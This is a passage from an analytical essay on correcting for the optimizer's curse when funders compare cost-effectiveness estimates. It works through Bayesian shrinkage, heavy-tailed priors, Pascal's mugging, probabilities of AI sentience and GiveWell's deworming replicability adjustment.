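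Senn adds that the other estimates do matter when the funder is unsure of the prior mean. She may have a prior for charitable projects in general but not know whether AI welfare projects tend to be better or worse than the rest, in which case the other AI welfare proposals are evidence about the whole group. In one of his examples, the prior mean is 0, the prior variance is 1 and the error variance is 0.5, so an estimate of 3, taken alone, shrinks to 2. With 99 similar options whose estimates average 1, the result depends on how much the options in the group differ. If they are all equally good, the estimate of 3 shrinks to about 1.01. If half of the prior variance lies between groups and half within them, it shrinks to 2, the same as when taken alone. If more of the variance lies within groups, it shrinks to slightly above 2, because the group as a whole looks better than expected.

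Some statisticians think Bayesian estimates may sometimes need adjusting for selection. Harville (2022) questions the claim in the title of his own paper, *Bayesian Inference Is Unaffected by Selection*, and considers an alternative. The practical difficulty for a funder is that she rarely knows what kind of selection took place before a figure reached her.

### Several lines of evidence

If two estimates of the same project have independent errors, their precisions add. With n equally good independent estimates, the error variance of their average is σ²/n, so α rises to 1 / (1 + σ²/(nτ²)). If the errors have correlation ρ, the variance of the average falls only to σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/n), which never drops below ρσ² however many estimates the funder collects.

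The following weights are for titotal's speculative charities, with an error of 200 and true values spread over 100.

| Number of estimates | α, independent errors | α, correlation 0.5 | α, correlation 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.29 | 0.23 |
| 16 | 0.80 | 0.32 | 0.24 |
| 100 | 0.96 | 0.33 | 0.24 |

Averaging sixteen independent estimates of a speculative charity's value would make the result as reliable as a single estimate for a well-measured charity. If the estimates' errors have a correlation of 0.8, however, averaging a hundred of them reduces the error less than averaging two independent ones. Errors in AI welfare estimates are probably strongly correlated, because analysts reuse one another's inputs. Shiller's demand and supply methods are more independent of each other, but they estimate only how many systems there will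 be.

A second independent estimate is also useful to a funder who doesn't trust any prior. She can choose a project using the first set of estimates, then commission a new estimate of that project alone. The errors in the new estimate didn't affect her choice, so the optimizer's curse doesn't inflate it. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* recommends the equivalent for machine learning, which is to test the chosen model on data that wasn't used to choose it. The new estimate is still noisy, so anyone who does have a good prior should shrink it too. It also contains any mistake that both analysts make.

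### Learning the prior from past cases

Internet companies often test a change to a product by showing it to some randomly chosen users while others see the old version. A large company runs thousands of these experiments and launches the changes that seem to work, so it is prone to the optimizer's curse, usually called the winner's curse in this field. It also has enough past results to estimate a prior from them, an approach called empirical Bayes.

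*Learning Across Experiments and Time* (2025) describes the standard version, in which the analyst estimates the prior mean and variance from all the experiments together. The analyst can't observe the true effects, but if the errors are independent of them, the variance of the estimates is the variance of the true effects plus the error variance, so an analyst who knows the error variance can subtract it. For example, the estimates for titotal's well-measured charities have a standard deviation of about 112. Subtracting the error variance, 50², from 112² leaves roughly 100², the variance of the true values.

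The method assumes that all the experiments come from one population, so it gives a change to a button the same prior as a change to the whole search engine. *Learning Across Experiments and Time* warns that this assumption is often false in practice, and that the standard method works poorly when it is.

Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues (2026), in the extended version of *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, tested such corrections on 167 experiments that Meta had later repeated with new participants. They used each experiment's first result to predict its second. Ordinary shrinkage reduced the average error from 1.280 to 1.121 thousandths, or by about 12%, and their own hybrid method reduced it to 1.012, 21% below the uncorrected error. The real improvement is probably larger, because the repeat experiments contain noise that no method could predict.

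The hybrid method shrinks small estimates a lot and very large ones hardly at all. When the prior mean is zero, it replaces the prior variance τ² with (V² + τ²)/4, so a larger estimate V gets a wider prior and a higher α. For titotal's speculative charities, it would correct an estimate of 400 lives to about 206, compared with 80 under the ordinary formula, and an estimate of 4,000 to about 3,960, compared with 800.

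The hybrid method leaves enormous estimates almost untouched. This makes sense for online experiments, where a few changes do have exceptionally large effects and the number of participants limits how wrong a result can be. In simulations by Mudd and colleagues, ordinary shrinkage was best when the prior was correct. When extreme true effects were much more common than the prior implied, ordinary shrinkage could do worse than no correction, while the hybrid method still helped. But using the hybrid method for AI welfare would be dangerous, because an enormous estimate there is more likely to come from a wrong guess about welfare per system than from an exceptional project, and the method would barely correct it.

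### The best correction depends on its purpose

Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, compared several corrections for experiments and found that none was best for every purpose. They distinguished three quantities. The selective winner's curse is the gap between the chosen option's estimate and its own true value. The global winner's curse is the gap between the chosen option's estimate and the true value of the best option. Regret is the value lost by not choosing the best option. If a charity is chosen because it is estimated to save 390 lives, but it saves 80 and the best charity would have saved 200, the selective curse is 310, the global curse is 190 and the regret is 120. The selective curse always equals the global curse plus the regret.

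When Berman and colleagues simulated two equally good treatments, cross-fitting was the least biased method. It uses half the data to choose the better treatment and the other half to measure it, then swaps the halves and averages the two results. When one treatment was clearly better, the uncorrected estimate was as good as any other. In simulations based on data from a commercial testing platform, shrinkage gave the smallest squared errors, which penalise large mistakes heavily. Berman and colleagues recommend the uncorrected estimates throughout for minimising regret.

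The last finding gives little reason to avoid using shrinkage to choose a project. In the main simulations, both treatments had the same number of participants and therefore about the same error, so shrinking both estimates towards their common mean could hardly change which treatment ranked first. Cross-fitting increased regret because it used less data for each choice. When a funder compares a health programme with an AI welfare project, one error is far larger than the other. This problem is closer to the one in titotal's simulation, where the correction reduced regret considerably.

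Berman and colleagues also point out two weaknesses of empirical Bayes. With only a few options, the estimate of the prior variance is very noisy. And if one option really is far better than the rest, shrinking its estimate towards their average undervalues it, which is what an advocate of AI welfare would fear.

### What AI welfare lacks

Meta could check its corrections because it had repeated the experiments, but nobody has measured how much welfare any project added to any AI system. Researchers therefore can't learn from past projects how much their effects vary or how wrong the estimates tend to be.

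A large collection of published estimates does not show how much to shrink them unless the size of their errors is known. The estimates for titotal's speculative charities have a standard deviation of about 224. That spread could come from errors with a standard deviation of 200 and true values with a standard deviation of 100, or the reverse. In the first case α is 0.2 and an estimate of 500 lives becomes 100. In the second α is 0.8 and it becomes 400. An online experimenter can tell the two cases apart by calculating the error from the number of participants, but an AI welfare analyst has no such calculation for a guess about what a virtual friend feels. Any error that all the estimates share is even harder to detect, because it moves them together without adding to their spread.

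A second team that repeats an analysis may share the first team's errors, so repeating an analysis is not equivalent to repeating an experiment. If both teams assume that welfare is proportional to computing power, their agreement is not evidence that it is. Disagreements between teams reflect only the errors they don't share, so calculating σ from them would make σ too small and α too large.

Researchers can check some of the inputs. They can already compare old forecasts of computing costs with current prices, and in a few years they can compare Shiller's median of 4.8 million digital minds in 2030 with the number of systems that actually meet his criteria. These comparisons would show how far to trust estimates of N. Estimates of welfare per system have no later measurement to be checked against, so anyone who calculates α for a complete AI welfare figure has to choose at least part of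 both σ and τ by judgement.

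## Estimates that span many orders of magnitude

How far to discount an AI welfare figure depends on the shapes of the distributions of true values and errors, as well as on σ and τ. The formula for α assumes that both distributions are normal. This simplification is fairly harmless for charities that save up to a few hundred lives per million dollars. But AI welfare estimates can differ by factors of millions, and over that range the shape of the distributions can matter more than the estimate.

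### When larger claims count for less

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, applied Bayesian shrinkage to extreme claims in its 2011 post *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)*. One of his cases was Pascal's mugging, a thought experiment by the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. A stranger threatens to use magic powers to harm an enormous number of people unless he gets a few dollars. The threat is almost certainly empty, but however small the chance that it is real, the stranger can name so many victims that paying him seems to have the higher expected value.

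An obvious response is to apply a discount that looks severe, for example by assuming a 99.99% chance that the threat is worthless. A threat of size X then still counts for 0.0001 × X, which grows without limit as X grows. Karnofsky argued that the proper correction is far larger. He measured the value of actions in standard deviations of the prior, so that the prior has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The stranger's claim is X, and it is so rough that the truth could easily be 0 or 2X, so Karnofsky set the standard deviation of the error to X as well. The weight α is then 1 / (1 + X²), and

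corrected value = X / (X² + 1)

A claim of 1 becomes 0.5, a claim of 10 becomes about 0.1, and a claim of a million becomes about a millionth. Above 1, the adjusted estimate falls as the claim grows. Karnofsky found this intuitive because a threat to harm one person is more believable than a threat to harm a hundred.

The result depends on letting the error grow with the claim. If the error stays at 10, α is 1/101 for every claim and the corrected value is X / 101. A claim of 10 still becomes about 0.1, but a claim of a million becomes about 9,900, so the stranger can again get his money by naming a larger number. If the error instead grows with the square root of the claim, the corrected value is X / (X + 1), which approaches 1 as the claim grows. The corrected value rises without limit if the error grows more slowly than the square root, and falls toward zero for the largest claims if it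 grows faster.

In ordinary units, Karnofsky's assumption that errors grow in proportion to estimates suits AI welfare figures quite well. An analyst who multiplies rough guesses is typically wrong by some factor, say 100, so an estimate a thousand times larger also has an error a thousand times larger. The normal prior is harder to defend, because its density ten standard deviations above the mean is about 10^22 times lower than at the mean. It therefore practically rules out exceptional projects before any evidence is considered.

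In the comments on the post, the philosopher Toby Ord agreed that estimates should move towards a prior, but thought that neither a normal nor a log-normal distribution was right for cases like Pascal's mugging. (A quantity is log-normal if its logarithm follows a bell curve.) He noted that even health programmes in developing countries don't quite fit a log-normal distribution, because some do net harm and others save as much money as they cost, which makes their value per dollar infinite. He considered it a useful approximation for them, however. Karnofsky answered that he found normal and log-normal distributions more reasonable for extreme cases than Ord did, and that most of his arguments didn't depend on them. But the formula X / (X² + 1) depends on the normal prior, and it looks quite different on a logarithmic scale.

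### The correction on a logarithmic scale

We can express the value of each AI welfare project as a multiple of the good that a dollar does in the well-measured health programme, which serves as the benchmark. Suppose an analyst estimates that a project is a million times as good as the benchmark, or six orders of magnitude better. The standard deviation of the error is two orders of magnitude, as worked out earlier. The funder's prior is centred on the benchmark with a standard deviation of one order of magnitude, so she expects about two thirds of AI projects to be between a tenth as good and ten times as good as the health programme.

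The weight α is 1 / (1 + 2²/1²), or 0.2. The estimate therefore shrinks from 6 orders of magnitude above the benchmark to 1.2, or about 16 times the benchmark.

But 16 is only the median, the value that the truth is equally likely to be above or below. A funder who wants to do the most good on average needs the mean, which is about 130. The two differ because errors that are symmetrical in orders of magnitude are lopsided in ordinary units. If a project is equally likely to be worth 1.6 or 160, the midpoint on a logarithmic scale is 16, but the average is about 81. For a log-normal distribution,

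mean = median × 10^(1.15 × s²)

where s is the standard deviation in orders of magnitude and 1.15 is half the natural logarithm of 10. After the correction, the remaining variance s² is α × σ², or 0.8. The mean is therefore 8.3 times the median.

Suppose the funder wants to be more open-minded and gives her prior a standard deviation of two. The weight rises to 0.5, the median to 1,000 and the mean to about 200,000. But the mean of this wider prior was already about 40,000, so she would have funded an AI project chosen at random without reading any proposals. Under this prior, a typical AI project is no better than the health programme, but about one in forty is at least ten thousand times better, and these rare projects dominate the mean.

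A rearranged version of the formula makes it easier to see how much of the result comes from the prior:

corrected mean = estimate^α × (prior mean)^(1 − α)

The estimate of a million raises the expected value fivefold with the wider prior, from 40,000 to 200,000, and ninefold with the narrower one, from 14 to 130. Even a large estimate lowers the expected value if it is below the prior mean. If the analyst had estimated that the project was 10,000 times as good as the health programme, a funder with the wider prior should have lowered her expected value from about 40,000 to 20,000.

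She also needs to know what kind of average the analyst reported. Another commenter on the post, Guy Srinivasan, noticed an inconsistency in the mathematical note behind it, by Dario Amodei. Amodei assumed that the logarithm of the error factor averages zero and that the factor itself averages one, which can't both be true unless there is no error. If half the estimates are 100 times too high and half are 100 times too low, the logarithm averages zero but the factor averages about 50. Srinivasan redid the calculation with error factors that average one and reached the same main conclusion, that a very noisy measurement rarely justifies a high corrected value.

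The size of the correction does change. With the narrower prior, an estimate of a million can lead to three different expected values:

- If it is the median of the analyst's own distribution, the expected value is 130, as above.
- If it is her mean, the expected value is only 16. With a standard deviation of two orders of magnitude, her mean is 40,000 times her median, so her median is only 25.
- If it comes from a method whose estimates average out to the true value in ordinary units, the expected value is about 1,100. Such a method must typically be 40,000 times too low, to make up for its rare but gigantic overestimates.

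AI welfare analysts are probably not usually that modest. Confusion between means and medians is more realistic, since the two are already far apart in Shiller's figures for the number of digital minds.

### When one distribution has a heavier tail

When the prior and the estimate are both normally distributed, the corrected value is always a compromise between them, even when they are so far apart that a compromise makes little sense. In one of GiveWell's illustrations, the prior is 0 and the estimate is 10, each with a standard deviation of 1. The corrected value is 5, five standard deviations from both. *Robustness to outliers in location–scale parameter model using log-regularly varying distributions* (2015) calls such a compromise undesirable because no source of information supports the values in the middle. It would be more natural to conclude that either the prior or the estimate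 is badly wrong.

With heavy-tailed distributions, in which extreme values are much more common than in a normal distribution, Bayes' rule can reject one of two conflicting sources of information in favour of the other. *Bayesian Robustness Modeling Using Regularly Varying Distributions* (Andrade and O'Hagan, 2006) credits Dawid in 1973 and O'Hagan in 1979 with finding conditions under which this happens. Roughly, an enormous estimate must come from either an extraordinary project or an extraordinary error, and the likelier explanation is the one whose distribution has the heavier tail. A funder should therefore largely believe the estimate if true values have the heavier tail, and largely ignore it if errors do.

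Tweedie's formula gives the size of the discount when errors are normal:

corrected value = V + σ² × (slope of ln f at V)

f(V) describes how common estimates of size V are, counting good and bad projects together. Among high estimates, larger ones are rarer, so the slope of log f is negative and the correction lowers the estimate. If true values are normal too, the slope gets steeper in proportion to V, and the formula reduces to the familiar one with a constant α. If true values have a heavy tail, f falls as a power of V. When that power is 1/V⁴, for example, the slope is −4/V and the discount is 4σ²/V, which gets smaller as the estimate gets larger.

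Estimates for titotal's speculative charities have an error of 200 lives. If the charities' true values follow a Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, a bell-shaped curve whose tails fall off as 1/V⁴ at large values V, an estimate of 4,000 lives is only about 40 too high. The hybrid method of Mudd and colleagues gives almost the same answer. If instead the true values are normal with a standard deviation of 100 and the errors follow the t distribution, the corrected value is about 4 × 100² / 4,000, or 10 lives.

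| Estimate, lives per $1 million | Both normal | True values have the heavier tail | Errors have the heavier tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 800 | 3,960 | 10 |
| 40,000 | 8,000 | 39,996 | 1 |

Suppose the true values and the errors follow the same heavy-tailed t distribution, except that the errors are twice as spread out. An estimate of 40,000 lives then has about a one in nine chance of being roughly right. Otherwise, the charity is ordinary and the estimate is almost entirely error. Charities with this estimate save about 4,400 lives on average, but hardly any of them save close to that number.

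The March 2026 tests of titotal's model examined the case in which true values have a heavier tail than the errors. titotal kept the errors normal and drew the charities' true values from t distributions with fewer and fewer degrees of freedom. This made the tails heavier, and the optimizer's curse steadily weakened. With the heaviest tails, the top charity's estimate was close to its true value, because the best charity was so far ahead of the second best that an ordinary error couldn't change the order. Merely skewing the distribution to the right had little effect, since the skewed curves looked almost the same at high values.

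This result is encouraging for anyone who thinks the best causes are vastly better than the rest, but it doesn't carry over to AI welfare. The errors in titotal's estimates stayed at about 200 lives however good the charity was, whereas errors in AI welfare estimates grow with the size of the estimate.

Heavy-tailed errors also justify Karnofsky's rule that the error grows with the claim better. A t distribution arises when each error is normal but its standard deviation varies and is unknown, so an enormous estimate again suggests an unreliable analysis. With three degrees of freedom, the inferred standard deviation of the error in such an estimate is about half the estimate. The funder therefore reaches Karnofsky's conclusion without assuming it, although she still needs a prior with light tails.

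### When the average becomes infinite

The essay *on priors* argues that the true effectiveness of charitable interventions most plausibly follows either a log-normal or a Pareto distribution, because many interventions achieve little and a few achieve a lot. In a Pareto distribution, the chance that a value exceeds x is proportional to 1/x^a, so a smaller a means a heavier tail. If the lowest possible value is 1, the mean is a / (a − 1), which is 3 for a = 1.5, 11 for a = 1.1 and 101 for a = 1.01.

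When a is 1 or less, the mean is infinite. Projects at least ten times as good are then at most ten times as rare, so each further order of magnitude adds at least as much to the average as the one before, and the sum grows without limit. A funder with such a prior can't use expected value to compare two unexamined projects, because it is infinite for both.

The article *Pascal's mugging* describes a reply to the mugging that comes very close to this problem. The reply uses a prior that gives a chance of roughly 1 in 10^n that someone can affect 10^n people. The stranger then gains nothing by threatening more people, since the threat becomes less likely in proportion to its size. But if the funder adds up the expected values for every possible n, the total is still infinite. To avoid this, her prior has to fall somewhat faster than the number of people rises.

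Even if the prior has an infinite mean, the corrected mean is finite when the estimate has log-normal error, because the chance that the truth lies n orders of magnitude above the estimate eventually falls faster than 1/10^n. If the error in orders of magnitude also has a heavy tail, the corrected mean can remain infinite. For example, a t distribution on a logarithmic scale has an infinite mean in ordinary units no matter how many degrees of freedom it has.

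Karnofsky (2014), in *Modeling Extreme Model Uncertainty*, ran into this difficulty when he reworked his argument with very heavy tails, and he used medians because the means came out unrealistically high. One of his examples is a charity that might save the equivalent of 10^50 lives. An analyst guesses a probability of one in a million, which gives 10^44 expected lives, but thinks the right figure could be anywhere from almost zero to 10^49, with each order of magnitude about equally likely. An estimate this vague provides almost no evidence about which values are more plausible, so combining it with a prior for charities in general barely changes the prior.

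Karnofsky could therefore turn down the stranger without assigning the threat an absurdly small probability. He could also still pay a dollar for a reliable 10/N chance of saving N lives, however large N is, which he wanted to be willing to do.

The approach works better for medians than for means. An uninformative estimate leaves the prior mean unchanged, and for the wider log-normal prior above, that mean is 40,000 times the benchmark. Karnofsky thought that his qualitative points also held for means, but acknowledged that it was hard to construct a very heavy-tailed distribution with a sensible mean. Choosing projects by their medians would require abandoning expected value. The hypothetical AI project with a 10% chance that the systems are sentient has a median benefit of zero, however many systems it helps.

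### Which tail is heavier for AI welfare

Errors in AI welfare figures multiply, so the tails of priors have to be compared in orders of magnitude. On that scale, even a Pareto prior noticeably lowers extreme estimates. Tweedie's formula implies that, for sufficiently large estimates with log-normal error, the posterior mean is below the estimate by a constant 2.3 × (a − 0.5) × σ² orders of magnitude, where a is the Pareto tail index and σ is the standard deviation of the error in orders of magnitude. With a = 1.5, the estimate is divided by about 1.6 if the error is a factor of two, as for a health programme, and by about 1.6 billion if the error is two orders of magnitude. A prior that barely discounted the largest estimates despite such errors would need an even heavier tail, and its mean would be infinite.

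The table below shows expected values, as multiples of the benchmark, under three sets of assumptions. The log-normal prior is the narrower one from before, and the Pareto prior starts at the benchmark with a = 1.5. In the middle column, the error in orders of magnitude is a third of the estimate's, so an estimate of a million, or six orders of magnitude, has the usual error of two.

| Estimate | Log-normal prior, error fixed at 2 | Log-normal prior, growing error | Pareto prior, error fixed at 2 |
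|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 33 | 120 | 4 |
| 1 million | 130 | 130 | 10 |
| 1 trillion | 2,100 | 62 | 3,400 |
| 10^18 | 33,000 | 40 | 600 million |
| 10^54 | 5 × 10^11 | 21 | 6 × 10^44 |

For estimates up to a million, the choice of assumptions changes the result by a factor of about 30 at most. The Pareto prior gives the lowest values in that range, because under it most projects are only slightly better than the benchmark. At 10^54 the results differ by more than 43 orders of magnitude, so the funder's answer depends almost entirely on which assumptions she accepts.

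The first column is the least credible for an estimate of 10^54. With its prior and error, estimates have a standard deviation of about 2.2 orders of magnitude, so this one would be 24 standard deviations above average. If an analyst does produce such an estimate, the funder should conclude that her prior is too narrow or that she has underestimated the error.

There is some reason to give true values a heavy tail. Software is easy to copy, so a project that influences how people treat all digital minds could be worth far more in some of Shiller's scenarios than in others. But projects that directly buy better lives for AI systems can do only a limited amount of good per dollar, because a dollar buys a limited amount of computing. To reach ratios like 10^54, a project has to affect a vast future population, so its true value also depends on whether anything done today will still make a difference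 when that population exists.

The grounds for heavy-tailed errors are stronger, particularly for welfare per system. Suppose an AI system performs a million times as many operations per second as a human brain. It has a million times as much welfare as a human if welfare is proportional to operations, but a thousand times as much if welfare grows with the square root of operations. For a system with 10^12 times as many operations, the two rules differ by a factor of a million. Measured in orders of magnitude, the disagreement doubles when the difference in operations doubles, which is the pattern in the middle column. No current experiment can show which rule is right.

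An estimate that is high mainly because many systems exist deserves a smaller discount than an equally high one that assumes each system has extraordinary experiences, because researchers can at least check the number of systems.

The middle column is therefore the most reasonable of the three for the largest AI welfare figures, but its low values depend on the prior. As the estimate grows, the result falls towards the prior's mean, which is 14 here with a standard deviation of one. With a standard deviation of two, it would fall towards 40,000, and a funder who ignored the estimate would still prefer the AI project to the health programme.

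## The chance of no sentience, and the risk of discounting twice

The logarithmic correction can make a project's value very small, but never zero or negative. Yet an AI system may feel nothing, and a project meant to help sentient systems may make their lives worse. A funder can allow for both by building her prior from three parts: the probability p that the systems are sentient, the probability q that the project helps them if they are, and a distribution for the size of the effect. If gains and losses have the same average size G, then

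expected value = p × (q × G − (1 − q) × G) = p × (2q − 1) × G

The analyst of the invented project assumed that it helps, so q was 1. If q is 0.6, the expected value falls to a fifth of the original estimate, and the project is two hundred times as good as the health programme instead of a thousand times.

### A lump at zero

This prior puts a probability of 1 − p on zero and spreads the rest over gains and losses. Good measurements can nearly rule out zero. Suppose half of titotal's charities do nothing, and the true values of the other half vary as before. An estimate of 250 lives for a well-measured charity lowers the chance that it does nothing from 50% to about 1 in 10,000, because errors that large are rare. The same estimate for a speculative charity lowers the chance only to 49%.

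A high estimate of AI welfare usually doesn't lower the probability that the systems aren't sentient. The analyst would multiply the same number of systems by the same assumed welfare per system whether or not they feel anything, so a high result is no evidence that they do. The probability stays the same until someone finds evidence about sentience itself.

The funder should therefore shrink the size of the effect first and then multiply by p. Suppose an analyst's estimate is a million times the benchmark and already includes a 10% probability of sentience. Without that discount, the estimate for sentient systems is ten million. If the funder uses the earlier, narrower prior for projects that help sentient systems, this shrinks to an average of about 210, and multiplying by 10% gives 21. If she shrinks the original million instead, she gets 130, about six times as much, because the weight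 of 0.2 then applies to the probability as well as the effect. It turns the factor of 0.1 into 0.1^0.2, or 0.63, as if the systems had a 63% chance of being sentient.

Multiplying by p is part of calculating the average outcome and would be necessary even if p were known perfectly, so it is not a discount for estimate error. The estimated size of the effect almost always needs shrinkage as well. Whether p and q need it depends on where they come from.

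### Help that turns out to be harm

A developer who trains a system to report contentment might hide its distress instead of relieving it. A campaign for AI welfare might start too early and turn the public against the idea. An analyst who models only the intended effect implicitly sets q to 1.

The expected value is very sensitive to q when q is close to 0.5. Raising q from 0.55 to 0.6 doubles it, and at 0.5 it is zero. If a project could also have no effect, the factor 2q − 1 becomes the chance of helping minus the chance of harming. With a 30% chance of helping, a 20% chance of harming and a 50% chance of no effect, the factor is 0.1.

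Gains and losses may also differ in size. If q is 0.6 and the average loss is one and a half times the average gain, the expected value is zero. An analyst who has carefully estimated the gain but guessed the loss should shrink the two estimates separately, because the guess probably has the larger error.

Uncertainty about q needs no extra penalty. A funder who thinks q is equally likely to be 0.5 or 0.7 gets the same expected value as one who is sure it is 0.6, provided the size of the effect doesn't depend on q. But q often comes from the people who propose the project, and they tend to believe in it. If they say 90% and the funder gives equal weight to their estimate and her own prior of 50%, she should use 70%. The factor 2q − 1 then falls from 0.8 to 0.4. With a prior of 50%, the expected value is always multiplied by the weight she gives their estimate, which here is one half. A funder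 who thinks well-meant projects usually do some good can use a higher prior.

### Choosing the most generous model

Researchers don't agree on a theory of consciousness, so an analyst estimating p has to choose one or more theories, or a list of observable indicators, and then decide how to score the system. Each choice lets her select among results, for example by trying five indicator lists and reporting only the highest.

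The effect is easiest to calculate with odds, the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false. Suppose a careful assessment would give a probability of 5%, or odds of 1 to 19, and five indicator lists give odds with independent errors of half an order of magnitude, roughly a factor of three. The highest of the five odds will typically be almost four times too high, which turns 5% into about 17%. A sceptic who picks the strictest list would err by the same factor in the other direction.

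Duffy's *Welfare Range and Probability of Sentience Distributions* describes how Rethink Priorities built caution into such a calculation for animals. For its prior, Rethink Priorities combined estimates that three researchers had published in 2019. A simulation then scored each species on indicators of sentience, such as navigating unknown paths. It compared the total with the score for processes that sometimes run unconsciously in humans, because an indicator that humans can show without awareness is weak evidence that a fly is aware.

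Duffy raises the ratio of the two scores to the power of one quarter before using it to adjust the probability, so a species that scores twice as high as the unconscious processes has its probability multiplied by about 1.2 instead of 2. Duffy calls the exponent somewhat arbitrary and considers one half or one sixth just as justifiable. The average probability rose from 85% to 92.5% for pigs, hardly changed for bees (45% to 47%), and fell from 46% to 29% for black soldier flies. Part of the fall may reflect missing research, since the model counts an indicator as absent when nobody knows whether the species has it. The same rule would also lower the estimates for AI systems.

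These probabilities already include a prior and a deliberately weakened response to the evidence. A funder who pulled them towards her own prior because "models of sentience are unreliable" would be correcting for a doubt that Duffy already allowed for.

### Combining a model with a prior

Suppose a model with no such caution built in produces a 30% probability of AI sentience. The funder's prior is 1%, and she gives the model a weight of 0.3.

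One way to combine them is to average the probabilities:

0.3 × 30% + 0.7 × 1% = 9.7%

The other way is to average the log-odds, the logarithms of the odds. A probability of 30% corresponds to odds of 0.43, and 1% to odds of 0.0101. Averaging logarithms is the same as multiplying powers:

0.43^0.3 × 0.0101^0.7 ≈ 0.031

Odds of 0.031 correspond to a probability of 3%. With the same inputs and weight, the two rules give results that differ by a factor of three.

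Averaging probabilities is right if the funder thinks the model has a 30% chance of being sound, which would make p 30%, and a 70% chance of being worthless, which would leave her prior unchanged. It is also the right way to combine rival theories of consciousness. If she gives 90% probability to a theory that rules out sentience in computers and 10% to one that implies a 30% chance that this system is sentient, p is 3%.

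Averaging log-odds treats the model as a noisy measurement, like the estimates in the formula for α. This assumes that the model never fails completely but that its odds are typically off by some factor. Going from 1% to 30% multiplies the odds by 42, and a weight of 0.3 reduces this to a factor of about 3. Duffy's exponent shrinks the ratio of indicator scores in a similar way.

The rules diverge further when one of the probabilities is extreme. If the prior were one in a billion, averaging probabilities would still give 9%, while averaging log-odds would give less than one in two million. If one probability were exactly zero, averaging log-odds would give zero, however little weight that probability had. Averaging log-odds is therefore unsuitable for combining theories when one of them rules out machine sentience.

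The 3% is a midpoint, like the medians on the logarithmic scale. If the right odds could easily be five times higher or lower, the average probability is about 7%, and the average is the correct figure to use in an expected value. Averaging probabilities seems the better default because, for most AI systems, the bigger doubt is whether the model's theory is true. Working in log-odds is better suited to doubts about how someone scored the indicators.

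Both averaging rules can fail if the model has its own prior. Suppose its designers started at 50% and the system's indicators lowered this to 30%. The indicators are then evidence against sentience, because they multiplied its odds by 0.43. Someone who starts at 1% and accepts this evidence should end up at about 0.4%, but both rules would raise her estimate. The funder should therefore find out what probability the model gives with no evidence before averaging.

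### When a discount has already been made

Suppose a researcher reports a 5% probability of sentience. If that is the raw output of one model, the funder should shrink it. But it may be a considered judgement, reached after the researcher looked at several models that gave between 10% and 40% and distrusted all of them. Combining it with a 1% prior, and giving the 5% a weight of 0.3, would produce 2.2% by averaging probabilities or 1.6% by averaging log-odds. Either result would cut the value of every AI project by more than half because of doubts the researcher had already counted.

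Making the same mistake with the size of the effect is worse. Shrinking a speculative charity's estimate of 400 lives once gives 80, and shrinking it again gives 16, so the estimate gets a weight of 0.04 instead of 0.2.

A few questions to the person behind the number help to tell the cases apart:

- Would you bet at these odds? Someone who says yes is reporting a belief. Someone who says "that's just what the model gives" is reporting an output.
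- If the model's result had been ten times higher, how much would your number have changed? If the answer is also tenfold, it contains no shrinkage.
- What did you believe before you built the model, and did you use it?
- Which doubts does the number cover? It might allow for mistakes in scoring the indicators but not for the chance that the whole theory is wrong.

The answers will often show that the number accounts for only some doubts, and then only the rest justify a further discount. If the researcher assumed that computers can be sentient in principle when estimating 5%, and the funder thinks there is an even chance that they can't, she should use 2.5%, which doesn't count any doubt twice.

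Analysts can also easily count the probability of sentience twice. Rethink Priorities estimated welfare ranges, which compare how good or bad an animal's life can get with the range for a human. Duffy gives two versions of these estimates, one that assumes the animal is sentient and one already multiplied by the probability that it is. The second version averages 0.148 for bees. An analyst who multiplies that again by the 47% probability of sentience gets 0.069. For silkworms, with a probability of 8%, the same mistake would make the result twelve times too low. Anyone adapting this method to AI systems needs to label the two versions clearly.

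### GiveWell's deworming adjustment

GiveWell has dealt with the same problem in a field with real data. Deworming programmes treat children for parasitic worms for around $1 each. SoGive, another charity evaluator, describes the main evidence as an experiment in Busia, Kenya, in which children treated for longer earned more 10, 15 and 20 years later. The gain was about 10% of income. GiveWell multiplies it by 0.13, which it calls a replicability adjustment.

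In December 2023, GiveWell's *How We Plan to Approach Uncertainty in Our Cost-Effectiveness Models* justified such a low factor on the grounds that nobody has replicated the result elsewhere and that it seems implausibly large given the modest effects on things like years of schooling, through which deworming would presumably raise incomes. GiveWell applies a factor of 0.74 to vitamin A supplements, which have been tested in more trials, and makes little or no adjustment to the results for seasonal malaria medicine.

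The factor of 0.13 is different from the shrinkage weight in the formula for α, which is about 0.04 here. GiveWell's prior for the effect was about 1%, and the experiment raised this to roughly 1.4%, so around two thirds of the final figure comes from the prior. The distinction would matter if the data changed. If the researchers had found an income gain of 20%, multiplying by 0.13 would give 2.6%, while the formula would give 1.8%. If they had found no gain, multiplying by 0.13 would give zero, while the formula would give almost 1%.

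The factor is also very uncertain. According to the summary of GiveWell's *Context on deworming replicability adjustment* (2020), anything from 0.05 to 0.3 could be appropriate, depending on judgement. The estimated value of deworming is six times as high with a factor of 0.3 as with 0.05.

Some critics wanted GiveWell to correct its final figures instead. Noah Haber, who won a prize in GiveWell's criticism contest, proposed putting a distribution on every input, simulating the result, and ranking programmes by a low percentile such as the 20th. *Why GiveWell should use complete uncertainty quantification* suggests a Bayesian adjustment of the final cost-effectiveness estimates.

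GiveWell replied that most of its inputs are already considered judgements, so a further penalty would push its estimates away from what it believes. In its simplified model of mosquito nets in Uganda, the best guess is 18 times the value of giving cash, and the 25th percentile is 7 times. Under Haber's rule, the nets would therefore be valued at less than 7 times cash, even if every input had already been corrected. If GiveWell did adjust the total, it would first remove the adjustments to the inputs and then shrink the total towards a prior for that programme.

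titotal agrees that adding a correction for the optimizer's curse on top of the 0.13 would be a mistake, because the factor already allows for lucky trial results. But titotal is not fully convinced by GiveWell's defence. GiveWell seems to assess each programme in isolation and ignore its own later choice among them. If one programme remains far more uncertain than another after equal scrutiny, GiveWell treats the two estimates as equally valid, which titotal suspects still favours the more uncertain one.

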